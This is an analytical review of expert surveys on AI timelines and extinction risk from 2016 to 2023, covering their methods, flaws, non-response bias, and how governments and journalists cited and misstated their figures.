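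The House of Lords committee knew some of the literature on AI forecasts. Its history of the field cites a study by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who argued that later writers had exaggerated how overconfident early AI researchers were. AI Impacts lists the study among works that cite its own research on timelines, so the committee had an indirect link to AI Impacts. But the study could not have included the survey's results, because the committee dates it to September 2016, eight months before the preprint.

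On jobs, where the survey had occupation-by-occupation forecasts to offer, the committee turned to economists:

- Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated in 2013 that about 47% of employment in the United States was at risk of automation with current or near-future technology.
- Jeremy Bowles applied the same method to the EU and got 54%.
- OECD economists looked at tasks within jobs instead, and concluded that machines could not yet take over most jobs completely.
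- John Hawksworth and Richard Berriman, using the OECD approach for the consultancy PwC, put up to 30% of British jobs at high risk by the 2030s.

These estimates disagree with one another about as much as the survey's answers do. But they gave the committee a share of the workforce, which the survey couldn't provide. Hawksworth and Berriman also broke their figure down by sector, with 56% for transport and storage and 44% for wholesale and retail. The survey's 50% dates of 2027 for truck driving and 2031 for retail work also suggest that these jobs are exposed to automation, but they don't indicate how many people would lose them.

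The FAOL forecast, that every occupation may become automatable by 2138, was even less useful to a committee concerned with retraining. The same probably held elsewhere in Europe. Franke found that economy or innovation ministries had written or led almost all of the 21 national AI strategies that EU members had published by May 2021. Those strategies focus on skills, data and support for business.

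The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for Congress, described expert opinion on general AI in two reports about six months apart. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020) stated that experts "generally agree" that general AI is "many decades" away. Its source was a guide to AI for managers without technical training, which Greg Allen wrote for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. *Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, May 2021) stated that most analysts thought general AI "unlikely to occur for a decade or longer", and gave no source.

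The two statements are compatible, since "a decade or longer" includes many decades. They would still leave a legislator with very different ideas of how soon to start paying attention. The illustrative curves fitted earlier to the survey's published dates give a rough idea of which one the survey supports:

| Question | Chance by 2031 | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 17% | 28% |
| FAOL | 8% | 12% |

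Harris's sentence fits either row. "Many decades" is a defensible description of the 50% dates, which in 2020 were 41 and 118 years away. But the claim of general agreement is not defensible, because respondents disagreed a great deal about HLMI, and the curve puts the chance of HLMI within 20 years at more than one in four. General AI, as the 2020 briefing defines it, needs only human-level intelligence across a broad range of tasks, so it should if anything arrive sooner than HLMI. If the service's analysts had consulted the survey, they would have had good reason to replace "generally agree" with "disagree". The survey's main strength was showing the extent of disagreement, but none of the official documents described here used it for that.

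A better sentence would probably not have changed what Congress did. The 2020 briefing's summary lists six questions for legislators, about funding, defence procurement, oversight, ethics, regulation and international competition. Military uses of existing AI raise all six, and none of the answers depends on when general AI arrives.

### What would count as influence on policy

Good evidence that the survey influenced policy would be a recommendation, budget or law that would have been different if one of the survey's numbers had been different.

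Suppose a defence ministry had decided to fund research on controlling general AI if the technology had at least a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. The aggregate forecast for HLMI reached 10% after nine years, so the ministry would have funded the research. The plain median reached 10% after 15 years and the aggregate forecast for FAOL after 20, so the ministry would have waited if it had used either of those figures. A memo that set out such a rule and cited the survey would be very strong evidence of the survey's influence. Minutes in which officials argued over the date would be weaker but still useful evidence.

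No known recommendation, budget or law from 2017 to 2022 uses the survey's forecast. Franke came closest by presenting the forecast to a parliamentary committee in her study, but her key recommendations don't use it. The Lords committee and the congressional analysts formed their views of general AI without relying on the survey.

This is a demanding test, and even the estimates that officials preferred don't easily pass it. The Lords committee called for significant public investment in skills and training, and it reported that estimates of the jobs at risk normally ranged from 10% to 50% over the next 10 to 20 years. The case for retraining holds at both ends of that range, and no single estimate decided the matter. The forecasts persuaded the committee, or helped it persuade others, that the problem was large enough to deserve money. If the survey affected officials at all, it probably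 did so in the same loose way, by making general AI a respectable subject for a couple of pages in a parliamentary study, though Franke's other sources could have done that too.

The test also detects action much better than inaction. An official who read that researchers expected human-level AI in about 45 years might reasonably have left the subject to a successor. That decision would have been an effect of the survey on policy, and quite possibly a harmful one if HLMI arrives early, but it would not have produced a recommendation, budget line or footnote.

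## 2019 to 2025: the surveys built on its questionnaire

Researchers kept asking the 2016 survey's questions, although officials made little use of the results. Baobao Zhang, from the original team, led a revised version in 2019. AI Impacts repeated the original almost word for word in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

The 2016 questions had known faults, so researchers who reused them had to decide whether to correct them. Rewording a question may produce better answers, but it makes it impossible to tell whether a difference from 2016 comes from new opinions or the new wording. Zhang's team rewrote many of the questions, while AI Impacts kept nearly all of them and added others.

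### 2019: an easier target

In September 2019 Zhang's team wrote to all 2,652 authors from the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences the 2016 survey had used. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports 524 replies, a rate of 20%. A technical error had left some questions out of part of the survey, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020. After excluding people who had skipped the forecasting questions or given impossible answers, the team had 296 respondents.

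The new respondents forecast "human-level machine intelligence", which exists when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is an easier target than HLMI as the 2016 survey defined it, because it leaves out the hardest tasks and ignores cost. Zhang had already put a very similar definition to the American public, so the team may have wanted to compare the two groups.

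The 50% date was 2060, almost the same as the 2061 of the 2016 survey, even though an easier target should be reached sooner. Researchers may have become slightly more pessimistic about progress, or they may have paid little attention to the details of either definition. The new respondents' answers aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because the year and the wording both changed.

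Zhang's team also changed the averaging. Two numbers describe each respondent's gamma curve: its shape, k, and its scale, θ. Instead of averaging everyone's probabilities year by year, the team took the median shape and the median scale and drew a single curve from them:

F(t) = G(t; median of k₁ … k_N, median of θ₁ … θ_N),

where G is the cumulative gamma curve. The team cited evidence that this method predicts more accurately, and extreme answers have less effect on it. With the new method, the 50% date from the 2016 answers is 2058 instead of 2061. A like-for-like calculation therefore moves the date two years later between 2016 and 2019, not one year earlier, and the difference isn't statistically significant in any case.

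The method seems to have mattered more for some milestones. The 2019 respondents gave a 50% chance of AI writing a New York Times bestseller by 2034. *Forecasting AI Progress* compares this with 2059 in the 2016 survey, but the original paper gave 2049. So about ten years of the apparent 25-year shift probably come from the difference in analysis.

The most informative part of the 2019 survey was a follow-up with the 2016 participants. Zhang's team wrote to all 352 of them, and 84 replied. The team matched 49 of these people to their earlier answers to the same version of the question, which used the old definition of HLMI. Their 50% date moved from 2062, 46 years after the first survey, to 2076, 57 years after the second. With only 49 people, this change could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that researchers brought their forecasts forward after watching three more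 years of progress.

The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in 2016. Most respondents were now judging the consequences of a less capable kind of AI, so the drop doesn't show that researchers had become less worried. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the 2% as the answer to "a similar but non-identical question".

The survey's other oddities persisted under the rewritten definition. As in 2016, people who named years for set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities version) gave forecasts for human-level AI about 57% shorter than people who gave probabilities for set years (the fixed-years version). Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia also gave forecasts about 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America.

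### 2022: the old wording returns

AI Impacts went back to the 2016 definition in its next survey. It explained that Zhang's changes had made much of the 2019 data "not directly comparable", especially since framing effects could be large.

Between 12 June and 3 August 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 authors from the 2021 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML. These were a random half of the authors, because another team was surveying the rest. AI Impacts received 738 replies, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%. It also contacted people who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys and asked them the same questions again, to follow them over time.

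AI Impacts first reported a 50% date of 2059 for HLMI, and Epoch AI used that figure in its review of forecasts. Later publications give 2060. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote that small changes to the code and better data cleaning shifted the result. The shift was so small that they still give the wait as 37 years.

The change between the 2016 and 2022 surveys looks larger in years remaining than in calendar dates. AI Impacts wrote in 2022 that the timeline had become "about eight years shorter", from 45 years to 37. Grace and colleagues later wrote that the expected date had moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. Both are correct, but six of the eight years are the time that passed between the surveys, so a researcher who named 2061 both times would have shortened their forecast by six years.

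The first report on the 2022 survey gave no combined date for FAOL because AI Impacts had not yet analysed those answers. AI Impacts warned readers that the HLMI date was therefore likely to be earlier than an overall estimate. It had still not added a FAOL date when it updated the page in May 2023. Grace and colleagues published one in January 2024, with the results of the following survey. The date was 2164, more than a century after the HLMI date that readers had been quoting.

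### 2023 and 2024: a larger sample

In October 2023, AI Impacts changed the sample much more than the questions. It added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR) to NeurIPS and ICML, and found email addresses for 20,066 people who had published in one of the six during 2022. About 18,459 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot that offered $50 to one group of about a thousand people and nothing to another. The group offered money replied more often, so AI Impacts decided to pay everyone.

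The 50% date for HLMI fell from 2060 to 2047, and the date for FAOL fell from 2164 to 2116. A different mix of researchers might have caused these changes, so Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the two original conferences with those from the four new venues. The two groups' dates differed by about three months for HLMI and six years for FAOL, far less than the changes of 13 and 48 years. Among people who had named years themselves, the changes were statistically significant (p = 0.0001 for HLMI and p = 0.005 for FAOL).

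AI Impacts added seven tasks to the list of milestones, including fine-tuning a language model and replicating a machine learning paper. It also added questions about nearer-term concerns. About 86% of respondents thought that false information spread with AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Another new question was about which traits the most advanced AI systems would have in 2043. The median respondent gave only one of the eleven listed traits, taking actions to attain power, less than an even chance.

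Respondents also chose the speed of AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. By contrast, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Opinion may well have moved a long way in three years, but the surveys offered different choices, and stopping wasn't an option in the ESPAI question. Repeating the 2023 question in a new ESPAI round would give better evidence of whether opinion has changed.

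AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked Effective Altruism Forum users for survey results from 2024 or 2025 in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. Grace replied two days later that the 2024 results "should be out soon", and AI Impacts promised them again in its FAQ. A commenter later quoted the promise as a reminder. The most recent ESPAI forecast in the survey section of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April 2026, is still 2047, so its readers have no ESPAI forecasts from after October 2023, although AI has changed a great deal since then.

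### Repairing the outcome question

Readers could not tell from the 2016 outcome question how much of the 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" referred to extinction. AI Impacts kept this question in 2022 but also asked some respondents another one "to better clarify what participants mean".

The additional questions all ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they name different causes. In 2023, AI Impacts added a version with a deadline. Each respondent saw only one version. Grace and colleagues reported the results.

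| Cause named | Deadline | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 149 answers, median 5%, mean 15.7% | 1,321 answers, median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 162 answers, median 10%, mean 20.5% | 661 answers, median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | Not asked | 655 answers, median 5%, mean 14.4% |

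These questions are better than the original for estimating risk because they describe the outcome more precisely and don't require respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. The version with a deadline can also be compared directly with Toby Ord's estimate of one in ten for the coming century, whereas the original 5% needed a rough correction first. The median answer was half of Ord's figure, but the mean was above his because a minority of respondents gave very high answers.

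The deadline made little difference. The mean was 16.2% without it and 14.4% with it, and the gap could be due to chance. Perhaps most respondents thought that if AI destroyed humanity, it would do so this century. Or they may have been inclined to give much the same answer to any question about AI and extinction.

Other comparisons suggest that respondents didn't interpret the wording strictly. In 2022, the median probability was 10% for extinction caused by a failure to control AI, but 5% for extinction caused by advances in AI generally. The first can't be more likely than the second, because it is one way the second could happen. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be noise, since different people had answered the two questions, or might come from the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to find a specific and vivid story more likely than a general one that includes it.

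The 2023 results make noise a much less likely explanation. The medians were again 10% and 5%, now with 661 and 1,321 answers. The standard deviations that Grace and colleagues report, 26 and 23 points, allow a rough check on the means. The standard error of the difference between them is

√(26²/661 + 23²/1321) ≈ 1.2 percentage points,

and the actual difference of 3.2 points is 2.7 times as large. Naming a cause probably did raise the answers, so the repaired questions have a framing effect of their own.

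The medians of the new questions are close to the 5% for "extremely bad", which Grace and colleagues take as a sign that most of the extremely bad outcomes people had imagined were extinction or something similar. The medians support that reading, but the means fit it less well. In 2023 the mean was 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, even though the first question gives extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome. People who must divide 100% among five outcomes may give each one less than they would if asked about it alone. Some respondents might also consider disempowerment bad but not extremely bad.

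The repaired question still combined extinction with disempowerment. AI Impacts explains that it included disempowerment because it cared about any scenario that would effectively end humanity, whether or not every person died. This was a sensible choice for people studying existential risk, but the answers don't give a separate probability for literal extinction, and a journalist who shortens the question to "human extinction" misstates what researchers answered. Grace suspects that extinction is a small part of the total, since some respondents wrote about other kinds of catastrophe in their comments.

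Even so, the new questions strengthen the evidence that many researchers saw a real danger. In 2016 that evidence came from a single question. By 2023 four versions of the question had each produced a median of at least 5%, and nearly every respondent had answered two of them.

### Three rounds side by side

The next table combines results from Grace and colleagues, AI Impacts and the original paper. It leaves out the 2019 survey because of the new definition.

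| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| "Extremely good" outcome, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Intelligence explosion argument has at least an "about even" chance of being right | 51% | 54% | 53% |
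| AI vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of HLMI, median | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Society should give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Russell's problem is less valuable to work on than others in AI | 63% | 40% | 30% |

A few of these figures differ slightly between publications. The original paper gives 48% for safety research in 2016, and AI Impacts gives 69% for 2022. The text of the 2025 journal article gives 2136 as the 2016 survey's date for FAOL, but its table gives 2138, which matches the 122 years originally reported.

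The forecasts and the attitudes to risk changed at different times. Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date for HLMI hardly moved, yet support for more safety research rose by 19 percentage points. Over the next year the forecast moved 13 years earlier, but support rose by only two points. Earlier HLMI forecasts therefore don't seem to explain why researchers became keener on safety. ChatGPT can't explain most of the rise either, because it came out a few months after the 2022 survey closed.

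The last row affects how to judge Ord's omission of the 63% who, in 2016, rated Russell's problem less valuable to work on. By 2023 only 30% did, and 31% thought it more valuable. Grace and colleagues are right that researchers did not generally value it more highly than other work, but the change since 2016 is among the largest in the series. Quoting the 63% as current opinion would now understate researchers' concern.

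Big changes in the expected date of HLMI evidently had little effect on what respondents thought would follow it. In all three rounds, the median respondent gave the argument for an intelligence explosion roughly even odds of being correct. Those asked about a dramatic speed-up in technological progress, for example by a factor of ten, gave it a median chance of 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty.

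Müller and Bostrom's poll reported an average of 18%, so it is fairer to compare it with the 2016 survey's mean for the "extremely bad" outcome, 9%, than with the often-quoted median of 5%. The machine learning researchers were still less worried on average, but the difference is smaller than the median suggests.

The rise in this mean to 14% in 2022 and its return to 9% a year later are harder to interpret. The answers to the extinction questions don't fit the explanation that researchers became more worried and then calmer. The mean for extinction from AI advances went from 15.7% to 16.2% between 2022 and 2023, with a standard error of about 1.9 points on the difference, so a five-point drop in it is unlikely.

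Changes in the survey may be a better explanation. In 2022, 559 of the 738 participants answered the outcome question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts also changed the order of the questions, though it kept the wording of the outcome question the same. According to its FAQ, half of the 2023 respondents first considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality. Someone who has just thought about those problems might read "extremely bad" differently.

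### Comparable answers or better questions

The case for keeping a flawed question is that its flaw may cancel out. Suppose that the date recorded in year t is D(t), the date researchers would give in answer to a perfectly neutral question is O(t), and the wording shifts their answers by w(t) years. Then the change between two rounds is

D(2023) − D(2022) = [O(2023) − O(2022)] + [w(2023) − w(2022)].

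If the wording has the same effect in both years, the last bracket is zero and the change in recorded dates equals the change in opinion, however large the effect is. This is the best argument for AI Impacts' policy, and it explains why the 13-year change after 2022 is more credible than any single date.

The table allows a partial check on whether the effect stayed the same. If HLMI and FAOL describe the same event, the gap between their dates comes entirely from the questions. That gap was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, so at least one of the questions affected people differently from round to round, unless the variation is chance. Chance could explain much of it, since only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

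This makes some trends much more reliable than others. From 2022 to 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. In 2023, people who named years put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, and people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Both are shorter than the previous round's combined estimate of 37 years, so researchers almost certainly expected human-level AI sooner than their colleagues had in 2022. From 2016 to 2022, however, the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date moved 26 years later, so whether researchers became more or less optimistic about full automation in those six years depends on which question one uses.

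The field's rapid growth also complicates comparisons with 2016, even when the wording is identical. AI Impacts could contact 1,634 NeurIPS and ICML authors for the first survey. For the second, half the authors numbered about 4,271, which implies a total of more than 8,500. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so at least half had entered it after the 2016 survey. A trend across these rounds therefore reflects both changes of mind and the arrival of new people. Only a panel, which surveys the same people again, can separate the two, and the 49 people whom Zhang's team followed had moved in the opposite direction from the later trend.

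Reusing the questions also preserved mistakes. In the fixed-years version, most questions ask for probabilities within 10, 20 and 50 years, but the HLMI question uses 40 instead of 50. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the difference was an accident in the 2016 survey and that they kept it for consistency. Zhang's team used 50 years with new respondents and 40 with the 2016 respondents it surveyed again.

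The list of milestones has also become dated. AI Impacts made minor edits to keep the descriptions accurate, but it kept every task from 2016, whether or not its own researchers thought AI could already do it. People who answered in October 2023, almost a year after the launch of ChatGPT, were still estimating when a machine would write a simple sorting program in Python. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, while HLMI had an earlier one. Forecasts of events that may already have happened are hard to interpret, and trends in those forecasts are even harder to interpret.

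The gap between HLMI and FAOL is the most serious flaw that the later surveys kept. After three rounds, Grace and colleagues still did not know what caused it, although a survey could have tested some of their possible explanations. AI Impacts could have divided the 774 people who answered the FAOL question in 2023 into four groups, varying whether the question included the HLMI question's assumption of undisrupted science and whether the preliminary questions about jobs were asked. Each group would have had about 190 people, nearly as many as the entire FAOL sample of 2022. Answers from the group given the original version could still have been compared with earlier surveys, though less precisely, and the other groups might have shown what caused the decades-long gap.

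The survey's extrapolation exercise asked how far each respondent's area of AI had come towards human level. At a constant rate, an area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would take 25 years to cover all of it. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL, so it gives some reason to prefer the earlier date. But an area such as speech recognition could reach human level long before machines can do everything, and Grace and colleagues caution that there is no clear way to infer one from the other.

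A survey can correct a question and still keep its results comparable with earlier ones, as both teams showed on a small scale. Zhang's team gave the new definition to new respondents and the old definition to the panel. In 2023 AI Impacts gave half of the people asked about safety research the original list of examples and gave the other half a list that also mentioned bias in AI models. The two groups' answers were practically the same, so AI Impacts could combine them and continue the series without any doubt about the change. It could have split the HLMI question in the same way, and each version would have received about 857 of the 1,714 answers, nearly twice the 461 of the previous year.

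Some faults can be fixed without new questions. AI Impacts publishes the anonymised answers, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* points readers to open-source code for repeating Adamczewski's analysis or trying a different one. A reader who dislikes the gamma curves or the averaging can replace them for every year at once, which keeps the results comparable across years. Faults in the wording can't be fixed this way, because nobody can go back and ask the researchers surveyed in 2016 a better question.

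## 2023 to 2026: the 5% figure in public debate and policy

In 2016, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, and most journalists ignored the figure or called it low. AI Impacts found the same median in 2022 and 2023, and this time campaigners and headline writers made it widely known. They mostly cited these later surveys, which added questions specifically about extinction.

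### A plane with a 10% chance of crashing

On 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the New York Times published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a guest essay by a historian and two founders of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone. They wrote that a 2022 survey had questioned "over 700 top academics and researchers" behind the leading AI companies, and that half of them gave at least a 10% chance that "future A.I. systems" would wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it to a comparable degree. Fortune (2023) reported on the essay the same day.

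Only 162 of the 2022 survey's 738 respondents answered the question whose median was 10%, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Another 149 answered a question about "future AI advances", which is closer to the essay's wording, and at least half of them gave 5% or less. Harari and colleagues had therefore combined the answer to one question with the wording of another. They could reply that the broader danger can't logically be less likely than the narrower one, but the median answer about the broader danger was lower.

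The essay also made the sample sound more selective than it was. AI Impacts had contacted people who had published a paper at either of two machine learning conferences, whether or not they were prominent or worked for a leading company.

In a talk with Raskin, quoted in BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, Harris instead said that half of AI researchers believed there was a 10% or greater chance "that humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". This version includes the cause, which the essay had left out, but omits disempowerment. BroBible's headline drops the probability, which makes it seem that half of researchers merely think extinction is possible.

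| Version | Who | Probability | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Half of 162 respondents | 10% or more | Extinction or similar disempowerment, from inability to control AI |
| New York Times essay | Half of "over 700" | 10% or more | Extinction or similar disempowerment, from future AI systems |
| Harris's talk | Half of AI researchers | 10% or more | Extinction, from inability to control AI |
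| BroBible's headline | Half of AI researchers | None given | Extinction, from AI |

A more accurate statement would have been that 48% of the 559 people who answered the original outcome question in the 2022 survey gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. AI Impacts had written two weeks before the essay appeared that "nearly half of people are at ten percent or more".

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that half of 162 is only 81 people. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt repeated her point in the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, and called it "quite a stretch" to turn 81 people into half of all AI researchers.

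In her 2025 FAQ, Grace replies that AI Impacts chose at random which respondents received which question. The people who answered any one question are therefore a fair sample of everyone who took the survey. For the 162, the standard error of the share giving at least 10% is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 162) ≈ 3.9 percentage points,

so the share among all the 2022 respondents was probably between 42% and 58%. In 2023, 661 people answered the same question, and 51% gave at least 10%. The small number of answers hadn't produced a misleading result. Going from the respondents to "AI researchers" is a much bigger step, because 83% of the people contacted in 2022 never replied.

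Correcting the percentage would hardly weaken the essay, since few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing either. The comparison with engineers is a bigger problem. Aircraft engineers can base an estimate on tests and past crashes, but the researchers had no earlier cases to use. Engineers who feared a crash would presumably also tell people not to fly. But when AI Impacts asked researchers later in 2023 what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic, slightly more chose faster progress than slower.

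### The British government's footnote

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit it hosted in late 2023, is the only government document among the 25 works that AI Impacts lists as citing the 2022 or 2023 surveys. Its main text cites surveys on when human-level AI might arrive and doesn't mention the 5% figure. In a passage on advanced general-purpose AI, the government writes that in some surveys the median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2035, "though these surveys have been critiqued". A footnote cites the 2016 survey, Zhang's 2019 survey and the 2022 survey, and mentions criticism of the 2022 survey's 17% response rate.

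The statement is about right for HLMI. In 2016, the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 15 or 20 years, depending on the question's wording, which means by 2031 or 2036. The statement would have been far off for full automation of labor, which respondents who named a year gave a 10% chance of happening within 50 years. The footnote lists 406 respondents for the 2016 survey instead of 352, but this doesn't affect the argument.

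The government relied on other evidence for the danger itself. It wrote that many experts consider losing control of advanced AI "a real possibility". Its footnote cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and more than 100 AI professors signed the statement.

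The 5% figure would have fitted well in the paper, because a signed statement doesn't show how common the worry is. Officials wrote the paper knowing about the survey and the criticism of its response rate, so they may have thought famous signatories were easier to defend.

The survey's figure would not have changed the paper's conclusion, because the government writes that the risks need further research "regardless of likelihood". It also states that the paper is not official policy.

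No use of the 5% figure has been confirmed in an analysis written for a legislature or in the International AI Safety Report, the review of evidence that governments commissioned after the summit. AI Impacts' list includes neither, but its last update was in January 2024, a year before the report's first full edition. The other policy works on the list are a review of risk assessment methods from the Centre for the Governance of AI and an open letter calling for an international treaty.

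### The January 2024 headlines

AI Impacts published the results of the 2023 survey in January 2024. Grace lists nine articles about them on her website, six of which have headlines about human extinction. Five of those six headlines give the chance as 5%. Semafor's was "Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity", and New Scientist, Gizmodo and Nature Briefing ran similar headlines. None of the 27 works that Grace lists for the 2016 survey mentions extinction or the 5% in its title.

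The 5% figure was the median answer from a group that disagreed widely, but these headlines present it as a shared belief among researchers. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. On the outcome question, one in ten gave at least 25%. The headlines also leave out disempowerment, which three of the four questions included alongside extinction.

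Some articles were also vague about who believed what. Gizmodo wrote in a caption that "some researchers" saw at least a 10% chance of extinction through loss of control, although just over half of those asked had given that answer.

AI Impacts had given journalists a better description in its announcement, writing that the median respondent gave extinction or something similar a chance of 5% or more, and that a third to a half of participants gave 10% or more. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi polled people on Twitter about how to describe the result and, like most of them, preferred "median of 5%-10% depending on framing, mean of 9%-19%".

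The same post explains why the difference between medians of 5% and 10% looks larger than it is. Hardly anyone answers 7%, so the median jumps from one round number to the next. If 47% of respondents answer 10% or more, the median is 5%, but if 51% do, it is 10%, so the headline figure could double if one respondent in 25 changed their answer.

### One median, two reactions

In 2017, the Daily Mail presented the 5% figure as relatively good news. In 2023, an essay in the New York Times used a similar result as a warning. The median answer to the outcome question was the same in all three rounds of the survey, so it cannot explain the change in tone.

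Other parts of the distribution did move. The share of respondents who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. But the share who gave it at least a 10% chance then fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, so by this measure researchers were less worried in the round behind the January 2024 headlines than they had been the year before.

The extinction questions that AI Impacts added in 2022 probably mattered more to the press, because they produced a number that seemed to need no interpretation.

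The larger change was in what people already knew about AI. Most readers in 2017 had never used a system that could hold a conversation. By the spring of 2023, millions had tried ChatGPT, and prominent researchers were warning about AI in public. Harari and colleagues could connect the survey to products their readers used, although the respondents had answered it in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

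Reactions to the 5% also depended on what people compared it with. It was a relief to those who expected scientists to predict doom, but an absurdly high chance of killing everyone to those who were thinking about aircraft, bridges or medicines. Neither comparison is a mistake, and both continued after 2023. In January 2024, for example, Business Insider ran the headline "There's only a 5% chance of AI making humans extinct".

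By 2026, public debate had largely moved on to estimates by famous individuals. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the reaction when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. It compares his estimate with Hinton's of 10% to 20% and Elon Musk's of up to 20%. The median researcher's 5%, given either for the next century or with no time limit, looks moderate beside these numbers. It is also three years old, and the researchers may have changed their minds since.

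### The people who did not answer

Critics of the survey reasonably suspected that people who worry about AI were more likely to take part. Some of these critics had been invited. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, told Scientific American that he had read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also received an invitation and didn't respond. She suspected that a survey like this attracts junior people, who get less email, and people "keen to have their voices heard". She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

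Grace answers most of these criticisms in the FAQ. The 2023 response rate was 15%, which she considers ordinary for such a large survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26% but predicted only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress", so most people who ignored it could not have been objecting to questions about extinction.

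Grace also notes that about 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end of the survey. If the extinction questions had annoyed sceptics, many of them should have given up when they reached them. She calculates that the medians would still be 5% even in the worst case, where the 5% who dropped out and another 5% who skipped the later extinction questions were the least worried people.

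Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who told AI Impacts they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% of respondents called the topic a particular interest, and Grace treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of AI safety researchers in the sample. AI safety enthusiasts therefore can't have produced the 5% by responding in large numbers.

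This deals much better with having too many worried people than with having too few sceptics. Dietterich has evidently thought about AI risk, so the answers of people who haven't don't show how he would have answered.

A rough calculation shows how many such sceptics it would take to change the result. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance. Suppose that a fraction x of the non-respondents stayed away because of their views and would all have answered less than 5%, and that the other non-respondents resembled the respondents. The share of everyone contacted who would give at least 5% is then

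0.578 × (1 − 0.85x),

which falls below one half when x is more than about 16%.

Grace has very little evidence about the value of x. In 2024 she asked non-respondents why they hadn't responded, and 12 replied. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they feared the consequences of such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems. She suggests that motives like these could account for something like 10% of non-respondents, though she considers this unlikely. At 10% the median would stay at 5%, but 12 replies are too few to rule out 16%. Even if x were that high, the median would probably fall only a few points, which would matter for estimating the risk but not for judging whether ordinary researchers take it seriously.

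Non-response may also have biased the answers in the other direction. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction. Women were about 66% as likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted.

### Funders and the choice of questions

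Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has come to treat AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Some researchers suspected that this connection had influenced the survey's framing.

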